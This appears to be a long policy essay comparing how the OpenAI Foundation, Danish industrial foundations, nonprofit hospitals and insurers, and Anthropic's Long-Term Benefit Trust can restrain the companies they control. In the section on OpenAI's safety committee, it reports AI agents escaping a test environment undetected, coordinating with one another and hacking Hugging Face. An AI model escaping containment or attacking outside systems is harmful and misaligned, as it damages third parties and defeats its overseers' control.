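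This gives Bonta advance notice but no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the change. Still, he has a much better chance of stopping a deal if he learns of it three weeks ahead rather than afterward. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the memorandum, which neither side can end alone.

The states have less formal authority over OpenAI than they had when the nonprofit managed the whole business. Not For Private Gain suggested that they might supervise it more in practice, because they now have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings with the company.

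### Did the charity get a fair price?

The dispute over money is sharper than the one over control. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI took more than $250 billion, and perhaps more than $500 billion, from its charity by replacing the charity's claim on profits above the cap on investors' returns with a 26% stake.

How much the charity lost, if anything, depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that investors' capped claims came to about $272 billion. If OpenAI ends up worth $1 trillion, those claims would have left $728 billion for the charity, whereas a 26% stake leaves it $260 billion. At $200 billion, investors' claims could have absorbed nearly everything, and the charity is better off with its 26%, or $52 billion. These sums leave out later fundraising, which would change both sides of the comparison.

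A fair price therefore has to allow for the small chance of enormous profits. If OpenAI had an equal chance of being worth nothing or $1 trillion, its average value would be $500 billion, roughly its valuation in October 2025. The charity's old claim would be worth $364 billion on average, nearly three times the $130 billion of stock it received.

OpenAI's best reply is that investors might not have kept funding it under the old structure, and that the nonprofit's 26% of a well-funded developer may be worth more than most of an underfunded one. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have refused a cap on their returns, but sees no reason to lift the cap for people who had already invested under it. This objection is strong unless the existing investors could have blocked new investment. Microsoft did have some power to object to the conversion, which it gave up as part of the deal.

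The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares. Not For Private Gain warned that a target of tenfold growth within 15 years would reward speed over caution. OpenAI's own wording was a tenfold rise "after 15 years", which would reward a high price at the end more than a fast climb, though the Foundation gains from a high share price either way.

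The California Attorney General agreed not to object, on the basis that the exchange was financially fair or reasonable to the charity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had advice from the investment bank Moelis. But outsiders cannot check the price without the terms of the warrant and the old caps on investors' profits. The public figures suggest the charity gave up a very valuable claim, though they don't show what that claim would have been worth if the deal had collapsed.

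OpenAI's chair argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the restructuring gave the charity a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, and that the charity will have more to spend as the company succeeds. He calls the result the industry's strongest form of mission-focused governance.

### Two boards, mostly the same people

The Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. As Foundation directors, these nine owe a duty to the mission, but as company directors they must balance the mission with investors' interests, except on safety. If the Foundation's board voted on replacing the company's directors, most of the voters would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

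The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve on its board but not the company's. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI. The *Report Card* dismisses this as the bare minimum. The Foundation did appoint only the one director required, but Christiano has the kind of expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for, and he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July.

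The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board decides who is independent. The *Report Card* alleges a pattern of self-dealing, citing documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold stakes in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's commercial partners. These ties give some directors a personal reason to want the company to keep growing and spending, though they don't prove that OpenAI got bad terms.

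Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did. But with so many directors on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She also warned that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, because it has to disclose so little.

### The richest charity in America

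The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By December 31 its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest American charity by assets. The total consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

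The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million that year to more than 200 organizations, or about $1 for every $4,000 of its year-end assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. That would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not legally a private foundation.

The comparison is harsh for 2025 because the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. Spending has since grown. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, puts new grant commitments at $1 billion over the most recent eight months of 2026, with several hundred million dollars already paid. OpenAI announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience" when it restructured, but gave no timetable.

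How the Foundation spends the money also matters. *Not For Private Gain* warned that the Foundation might avoid funding safety research that could expose risks in OpenAI's models, or might pay for training programmes that teach people to use ChatGPT. Large grants would not show that the Foundation controls the company, because a charity could give away billions of dollars every year without questioning a model release.

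### Has the committee ever halted a release?

There appears to be no public record of the Safety and Security Committee ever halting a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the most serious incident of its first year under the new structure: its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *Report Card*, the agents escaped undetected and coordinated the attack with one another. Shortly before, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks.

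Halting a release would not have prevented the attack, because the agents escaped during OpenAI's internal work. The committee could have used its broader authority over safety practices in model development to demand stronger containment in advance, but OpenAI has not had to publish what the committee asked for.

The lack of a public record is therefore only weak evidence that the committee has been passive, because it may have delayed a model privately or won changes by threatening a delay. Any pause after the attack did not last for every product, since in early December OpenAI was planning to release GPT-6.2 Cyber, from a line of models that find software weaknesses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In 2025, Not For Private Gain had proposed that the attorneys general address this uncertainty by requiring a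 written record of each important safety decision when the committee makes it. It also called for full-time committee staff, since part-time directors can hardly oversee thousands of employees by themselves.

### Lawsuits and the delayed share sale

In reply to a records request from EyesOnOpenAI, the California attorney general's office had confirmed by July 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI. In September it announced an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported that it then subpoenaed the company. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16.

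California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security and alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its products (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The suit shows that an attorney general is willing to confront OpenAI. But a state could make allegations like these against any company, whoever owned it, so the suit is not yet evidence that charity law can make the Foundation restrain OpenAI.

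Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, challenged its move away from its nonprofit origins in a $150 billion lawsuit, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the new structure in place, and the attorneys general remain its most important outside enforcers.

OpenAI has put off its stock-market debut. Altman said in September that it would not happen in 2026 because, "given everything happening with safety", it was an ill-advised moment (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had wanted $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI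 Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Safety may be the real reason for the delay, but OpenAI also has a financial reason to wait, since it is struggling to get the valuation it wants from private investors.

Bracy expects OpenAI to be the first company under a charity's control to go public in this way, and EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, to make the company disclose the risks to investors. Full disclosure could also help the Foundation, because shareholders who have read that a charity may halt a profitable release will find it harder to complain if it does.

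### The five questions

1. Who chooses the directors? The Foundation's board does, through its Class N stock, and it also chooses its own future members. Because nine of its eleven directors sit on both boards, the company's board largely chooses itself.

2. Who can stop a release or a use? Altman makes the ordinary decision, and the Safety and Security Committee can overrule him. Its explicit power to halt covers releases. Its power over a customer's use of a model already on sale is less clear, and depends on whether that use counts as a safety or security issue.

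3. Who can change the rules? The company cannot change its mission or weaken the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent. The Foundation can agree to either after giving California notice, so the lock depends on its directors' loyalty and on an attorney general's willingness to sue them.

4. Who can enforce the rules in court? The attorneys general can enforce the Foundation's charitable duties and the commitments they obtained. The Foundation can enforce its contracts with the company. Members of the public, though they are the charity's beneficiaries, generally have to persuade an attorney general to act.

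5. Does the overseer have its own information and money? The Foundation has unusually strong rights to information. The company must give it the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the last word on what is reasonable. It can afford independent experts many times over, but nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI stock.

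## Foundation-owned and nonprofit firms in other industries

The OpenAI Foundation has had its present powers for little more than a year, but charities have controlled large companies for much longer. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has controlled its brewery since 1882. Records like this can show whether charitable owners behave differently from other owners over decades. Researchers can also compare patient death rates at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals and nursing homes, where both kinds of owner do the same work.

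### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a self-governing foundation that controls an operating company. The company's founder usually creates the foundation late in life and gives it a controlling block of shares. Danish law makes this gift irrevocable. The foundation's directors normally choose their own successors, though the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping company Maersk.

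A foundation's directors get a fixed fee and no share options, and neither shareholders nor a hostile bidder can remove them. Standard economic theory predicts that an owner like this will let the firm's managers grow lazy.

Many charters put the business ahead of charity. The Hempel Foundation's first duty is to secure the continuation and development of the Hempel company, and only then does it give profits to good causes. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the shares, but a separate industrial trust has nearly all the votes. The foundation can spend its dividends on hospitals and research but can't direct the company's business.

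Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, distinguish charities that own a company for its income from those that own it so that the company itself serves a mission. They put Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg, Ikea and Rolex in the income group and argue that these companies pursue profit much as their competitors do. They criticize Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Nonprofit Enterprise*, for treating nonprofit-owned businesses in general as driven by a social purpose. OpenAI began in the mission group, but Eldar and Ørberg think its 2025 restructuring moved it toward the income group.

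### Survival, debt and profit

The most detailed Danish study, *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with tens of thousands of other companies, adjusting for size, industry and profitability.

| Foundation-owned companies' | Compared with all other companies | Compared with family companies |
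|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 percentage points higher | 6 points higher |
| Managers leaving each year | 0.07 fewer per company | 0.03 fewer (weak evidence) |
| Chance of closure or takeover | Lower | No clear difference |
| Score on a long-term index from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.010 higher |

Foundation-owned companies also survived longer, with a 30% chance of lasting past age 40, compared with 10% for other companies. This comparison overstates the difference, because founders often transfer a company to a foundation when the company is about 30 years old, and companies that fail before then never become foundation-owned. But the gap remains among companies that had already reached 30. By age 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others.

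The long-term index combines nine measures of investment, employment and finance. The difference of about 0.01 is tiny, and most of it came from the finance measures. On the investment measures, larger foundation-owned companies scored below other companies of similar size, though the data on research spending were poor. The clearest difference is therefore financial caution, which helps a company survive a bad year.

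The foundations also responded to poor results. After a year of losses, management departures rose more sharply in foundation-owned companies than in others, enough to cancel their usual advantage in management continuity. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that a foundation may find it easier to replace a manager than a family does to replace a relative.

International evidence on profit is more favourable. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared listed companies under foundation control with family- and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries, using a sample of 296 companies from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies' annual return on assets, before interest, tax and depreciation, was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. They also spent more on buildings and equipment, by about 1.1% of assets, and their valuations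 held up better during the financial crisis.

It is hard to know how much of this the foundations caused, because founders are more likely to endow a foundation with a strong company than a failing one. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder could predict profits that far ahead. That reasonably answers the idea that founders forecast well, but a strong brand or company culture can last for decades under any owner. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive. Foundations that own companies, including Novo Nordisk's, also helped pay for the research, as Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in a *Corrigendum* to the Danish study.

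This research comes closest to measuring restraint when it compares environmental and social ratings. Foundation-owned companies scored higher from 2003 to 2020, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*. But such ratings give credit for policies and reporting, and a company with excellent policies can still sell something harmful. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise its part in the diesel scandal, in which carmakers used engine-control software to cheat on emissions tests.

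### Novo Nordisk: refusing a merger, replacing a board

In the 1990s and 2000s, Novo Nordisk was losing ground in diabetes drugs, and its managers considered merging with several other drug companies. Its foundation refused to give up control without clear evidence that a sale would leave it much better off. The company stayed independent and kept working on GLP-1 drugs, the family that now includes Ozempic and Wegovy. According to Eldar and Ørberg, competitors had abandoned similar projects because of severe side effects.

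The decision eventually made Novo Nordisk Europe's largest drug company, and regulators had to approve the drugs before anyone could sell them. But a patient owner made it possible to continue with a risky product after others had stopped, which is the opposite of what people worried about AI usually hope such an owner will do.

The foundation intervened more openly in 2025, when Novo Nordisk was trying to revive sales of Wegovy and had just changed its chief executive. The board proposed adding a few new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted more extensive change, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors*. On October 21 the company announced that the two sides could not agree and that seven directors would leave, including the chair, Helge Lund.

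Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates on November 14 (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016. The only directors who stayed were four employee representatives and the head of the foundation's holding company. Among large outside investors, Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager abstained and the Californian teachers' pension fund CalSTRS voted against the change. But the foundation had 77% of the votes, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*.

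The motive appears to have been commercial. The two sides disagreed publicly about how fast to renew the board of a company that was losing ground in its most important market, and neither raised concerns about product safety or the foundation's grants. A commercial motive is consistent with the foundation's charter, which requires it to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business as well as to support science and health care.

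Still, the foundation took 24 days to remove the people it had lost confidence in, and the change lasted, unlike the one OpenAI's nonprofit board attempted in 2023. The foundation had a new chair ready who already knew the company. Novo Nordisk's staff also had less power to undo the decision, because they could not take the company's patents and factories to a competitor.

By acting this quickly, the foundation lost some of its distance from the company. Deccan Herald listed Sørensen as not independent. According to BioSpace, Sørensen told investors that he meant to stay for two or three years and that the foundation did not want to be so involved in the long term. Lars Green replaced him in one of his other posts, as chair of Novo Holdings, which manages the foundation's investments.

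### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey left control of his chocolate company to a trust that supports a school for children in need. By 2002 the trustees held most of the votes at Hershey, and most of the school's wealth was in Hershey stock. That July they announced a plan to sell the controlling stake and diversify.

Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30, and Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, offered $12.5 billion for the company. But people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. He won a preliminary injunction, the trustees of the charitable trust that controlled Hershey abandoned the sale, and the share price fell to $65.00 (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*).

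The attorney general argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls the state's handling of the case outrageous, saying it overturned basic principles of trust law. Hershey had created the trust for the school's children, and its trustees had a respectable financial reason to sell.

Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion and conclude that it left society worse off. The estimate is easier to accept than the conclusion, because a buyer may pay a high price partly because it expects to close factories, and the share price does not include the harm to the town. But the school bore part of the shareholders' loss and kept the risk of having most of its trust's investments in one company. In 2016 the trust owned close to a third of Hershey's shares, which made up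 more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, the Lincoln Daily News reported.

The trustees' own record was also flawed. The attorney general's office later investigated their pay, their conflicts of interest and the trust's purchase of a golf course. It reached settlements with the trust in 2013 and 2016, and several long-serving trustees agreed to leave under the second. Hershey's long independence is therefore little evidence of how well anyone was looking after the school.

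### Nursing homes and hospitals

Hansmann's explanation for nonprofits, that customers cannot always judge what they are getting, fits nursing homes well. A family choosing one can see the lobby but not how often staff will turn a bedridden patient at night.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied what happened to American nursing homes after private-equity firms bought them. These firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. The homes they bought took in healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading. Because most patients choose a home close by, Gupta and colleagues compared similar patients who differed in how close they lived to a private-equity home relative to other homes. This difference affected which home patients chose but should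 not have affected their health directly.

Going to a nursing home owned by a private-equity firm raised short-term deaths by about 11% among patients whose choice of home depended on distance. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked about 3% fewer hours per patient after a private-equity firm bought a home. This is good evidence that a strong profit motive can damage quality that customers can't see, but weaker evidence for charitable ownership, because most of the other homes in the comparison were also for-profit.

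*Quality of Care in For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Nursing Homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies. In 40 of them, every statistically significant comparison favoured nonprofit homes, and in three, every such comparison favoured for-profit homes. The rest had mixed results or found no significant difference.

The evidence on hospitals is less clear. A 2002 review of 15 studies, led by P. J. Devereaux, found that patients in American for-profit hospitals had about a 2% higher risk of death than patients in nonprofit ones. *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care* (Eggleston, Shen and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 31 studies and found that the difference between the two types depended heavily on the region, period and data studied.

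Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) studied 237 American hospitals that switched to for-profit ownership between 2003 and 2010. The hospitals' finances improved, but their death rates changed no differently from those of similar hospitals that had not switched. Doctors' professional duties and outside inspections may limit what any hospital owner can do. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals also compete for the same patients and payments, which may make them behave alike.

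AI safety testing is more like nursing-home care than the work of a well-inspected hospital, so a charitable owner could help by removing a reason to skimp on it. But a nursing home that skimps harms its own patients, whose families may complain or move them. Many of the people an AI model could harm are not customers and have no such recourse.

### What happened when nonprofit insurers converted

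Many American health insurers began as nonprofits, and some converted to for-profit companies from the 1980s onward. Charitable assets generally must stay in charitable use, so each conversion raised the question of what the nonprofit was worth.

When the California health insurer Health Net converted from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 1992, it funded the California Wellness Foundation with about $300 million. The following year, Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public. Blue Cross argued that it had not converted, because the parent was still a nonprofit, and so did not owe the public its full value. State regulators and consumer groups disagreed, and the dispute ended in 1996 with more than $3 billion going to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California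 HealthCare Foundation.

WellPoint's shares traded publicly, which made it much harder to argue for a low price. Without a market price, a regulator has to rely on appraisals, which managers can influence. In 2003, Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected the $1.37 billion sale of the nonprofit insurer CareFirst to WellPoint, partly because he thought the price was too low and objected to the bonuses planned for executives.

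A good price also doesn't guarantee that the money will go to a charity. When Empire Blue Cross converted in New York in 2002, the state took 95% of the proceeds for its own health spending and left 5% for a foundation.

The new foundations generally got money without lasting control. In California, the rules for using the Blue Cross name limited how many votes one shareholder could cast. The foundation that received WellPoint stock therefore had to put most of its votes in a trust and sell its shares over time. It could pay for clinics, but it had no real say over WellPoint's premiums or which claims the company refused. Unusually, the OpenAI Foundation has kept the power to appoint the company's board.

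### Patience is not the same as restraint

Foundation owners have mostly kept companies independent, limited their debts and given managers time. The research on industrial foundations includes no case of a foundation stopping its company from selling a profitable product because the product endangered outsiders. Researchers mainly studied finance, so they may have missed such cases, but these are very unlikely to be a prominent part of the record.

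The nearest examples are Det Norske Veritas and Lloyd's Register, two foundation-controlled companies that inspect and certify ships and other equipment. Eldar and Ørberg class both as mission-driven because they set technical standards where regulation may be weak. However, these companies sell safety, so caution usually helps their business, whereas an AI developer loses sales when it holds back a model.

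Patient ownership could still make restraint easier, because a developer with little debt and an owner that never plans to sell can survive a six-month delay better than one that must refinance soon. Frontier developers do not fit that description. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth themselves, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have needed enormous sums from outside. Eldar and Ørberg consider dependence on outside investors the main danger to a mission-driven company, and their leading example is Microsoft's influence when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman.

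The older cases suggest that a charitable owner is more likely to act when its board is separate from the company's. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish companies and found that those whose foundations had clearer, more independent governance performed better. In related work, they found the same for companies whose foundations kept more distance from the managers, and they suggest that this distance makes directors see decisions as an outside owner would. Because they measured financial performance, their findings support separate boards as a way to get independent judgment but do not show whether that judgment would favour safety. At OpenAI, the two boards largely overlap, so the foundation has little independence from the company's board or distance from its managers.

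A charity also has more freedom if its wealth doesn't depend on one company. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, once had all its assets in the drug company Wellcome. Its trustees struggled to reconcile the company's need to invest with the charity's need for steady income, and in 1995 they sold their remaining shares to Glaxo. The sale made the trust's finances safer and let it plan its grants with more confidence, but the trust gave up any say over the company's drugs. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock would, at least on paper, let it diversify without giving up its say over OpenAI.

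Outside supervision matters too, and Denmark has the clearest evidence. A government survey found that 64% of its industrial foundations paid out nothing in 1982. After a 1984 law tightened the rules, regulators could press foundations to give more. One foundation with large surpluses said it had to keep the money because competition was fierce, but the regulator ordered it to make distributions.

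That regulator could settle the matter by reading the accounts. Pennsylvania's attorney general had to weigh a school's finances against a town's jobs, and did so during an election campaign. A supervisor checking whether an AI developer had been careful enough would have a harder job than either. Eldar and Ørberg note that nobody has a concrete way to measure whether AI is being developed responsibly. They suggest that regulators require companies to disclose how their activities serve the stated mission, and then continue to monitor the companies. This would work only if the regulator could test a developer's models itself or hire people who can.

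## Trusts and special shares: Anthropic and earlier examples

The OpenAI Foundation gets poorer if it holds back a model that investors were counting on. Anthropic avoids this problem by letting a trust with no claim on its profits elect most of its board, so the trustees can favour caution without losing money. But because the trust has no money in the company, it can rely only on its legal powers, and Anthropic's founders have strong legal powers too.

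### How a body with no stake can elect a board

Delaware law allows a company to create classes of stock with almost any mix of rights. A charter can give one class the sole right to fill certain board seats but no dividends or share of the proceeds from a sale of the company.

Anthropic created a class like this, Class T, in 2023 and gave it to its new Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim is to see that Anthropic balances profit with its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue the trustees for mismanaging its property. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so somebody else must be able to enforce its terms. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance,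 2023), the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough.

The trust has places for five trustees. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Anthropic said in an earlier announcement that the existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees may not have a financial stake in the company. They can advise its leaders but have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

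At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to fill four of them.

### Five classes of stock

The table shows the structure that took effect with the November 2026 share sale. It is based on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with details from Zinner and Lichtenberg.

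| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | The public, founders and other investors |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the seven founders |
| F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | A company owned by seven founders |
| N | None, except where the law requires them | Full | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google |
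| T (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The general vote covers most matters put to shareholders, including the election of the other three directors. The founders' share decides it even if every other shareholder votes the other way. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they generally could not affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote".

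Investors accepted these terms. Zinner puts the total raised at nearly $120 billion before costs, including $26 billion from a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies, all of which received Class N stock. After the sale, Amazon held about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, and neither had a general vote. Both have other leverage because they supply Anthropic with computing power.

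### The founders' share

Seven founders own the company that holds the Class F share: Dario Amodei (Anthropic's chief executive), Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) notes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann is not among them, though Anthropic told Dina it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

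No founder controls the share alone. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes generally follow those of the Class A stock. For example, if Class A holders split 70 to 30 over a merger, the share's votes would split the same way. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the share, but it disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

The founders' share of the votes is much larger than their share of the equity. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Their combined stake is roughly 10% of the company, an estimate based on Lichtenberg's figure of about 5% for the 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund. If the founders keep their pledges to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general vote.

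### If the trust's directors oppose a release

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model, and the four directors elected by the trust think it is too dangerous. With four of the seven votes, those directors can order the managers to wait, or replace the chief executive if he refuses. The founders cannot use their Class F share to reverse the decision, because shareholders do not vote on releases. They generally cannot remove the four directors either, because that power belongs to the trust.

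But the release goes ahead if one of the trust's four directors sides with the other three. The trustees could replace that director, but only if they heard about the disagreement in time. They also cannot tell their directors how to vote, because the directors have the usual public-benefit duty to balance profit and purpose and must use their own judgment.

According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If that approval were withheld, the seat might stay empty, leaving the board split three to three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive usually broke ties under the charter in force before the share sale. Under that rule, Dario Amodei could have approved a release that all three of the trust's remaining directors opposed.

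### If the founders want to change the trust

The founders alone could not easily abolish the trust's powers. The trust's directors could refuse to propose the necessary charter amendment. A class of stock also normally gets its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could vote no.

The founders therefore cannot overrule the trust alone, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing them to do so together with employees. Employees hold Class E stock, which carries limited votes, and they would apparently use those votes to help overrule the trust.

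It is hard to predict what employees would do. Many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution, so they might side with the trust. But they work for the founders, and many own stock that would lose value in a long delay. At OpenAI, nearly the whole staff backed Sam Altman against the board in 2023. If Anthropic's founders and staff agreed that a rival was about to overtake them, the trust might lose just when its caution mattered most. The power to defeat the trust could also rescue the company from foolish trustees, which is a good reason to have some kind of override.

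### If too few founders remain

If five of the seven founders left the group, their special share would disappear after 90 days. Ordinary Class A shareholders would then elect three directors and decide most other shareholder votes. The trust would still elect the other four directors, because its share has no expiry date.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. But he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and its membership supports that view. In October 2026 its chair was Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees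 but left in 2024.

These trustees are well qualified to judge whether a company is honest and competently run, but they would need a lot of technical help to judge whether a model might deceive its testers. The directors they choose matter more, since directors make the decisions, but the known appointees come mostly from business. They include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

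### Empty seats and quiet trustees

The trust has been slow to use its main power. It gained the right to choose a director in 2023 but first used it in May 2024, when it appointed the software executive Jay Kreps. Judging by loops' account of who elected whom, Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave directors chosen by the trust a majority for the first time. Kreps resigned the following month, ending that majority after about five weeks.

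The trustees had not replaced Kreps by October 7, more than four months later. During that time the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and Dario Amodei could break a tie. The trust was also one trustee short when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

There appears to be no public example of the trust changing one of Anthropic's decisions, but its trustees have begun to speak in public. They wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company intends to publish a public benefit report every year.

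We can conclude little from the lack of a public clash, because trustees who choose directors well may never need to confront the company, and outsiders would not see a private warning. The empty board seat is more worrying. The trust could have filled it without confronting anyone, and by leaving it empty, the trust lost its majority while Anthropic was preparing the largest change to its ownership so far.

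### Was the trust powerless?

When Anthropic announced the trust, it called it an experiment with a failsafe that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed how large these supermajorities had to be or who could form them. If Amazon, Google and a few venture capital firms could, the trust would be least able to resist the investors with the most money at stake.

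*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined the company's charter and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Changing the trust's powers in the charter required the consent of at least 75% of the board as well as a stockholder vote. On a board of five, four directors had to consent, so any two could block a change, and the trust was due to elect three. But the charter could not rule out changes through the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

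The secrecy lasted until shortly before the share sale. In early October 2026, loops found nothing in the latest charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement. An unpublished voting agreement might also limit the trust's choice of directors. On October 22, *The Wall Street Journal* still described the trust as opaque, in a report that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic published its prospectus four days later.

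"Powerless" is too strong a description of the trust. According to the prospectus, the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, and the largest corporate investors have no general votes to use against it. But if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, others can overrule the trust against its will, which was the critics' main suspicion. The trust is well protected from outside investors acting alone, but not from founders and employees who agree with each other.

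### The case for founder control, and the case against it

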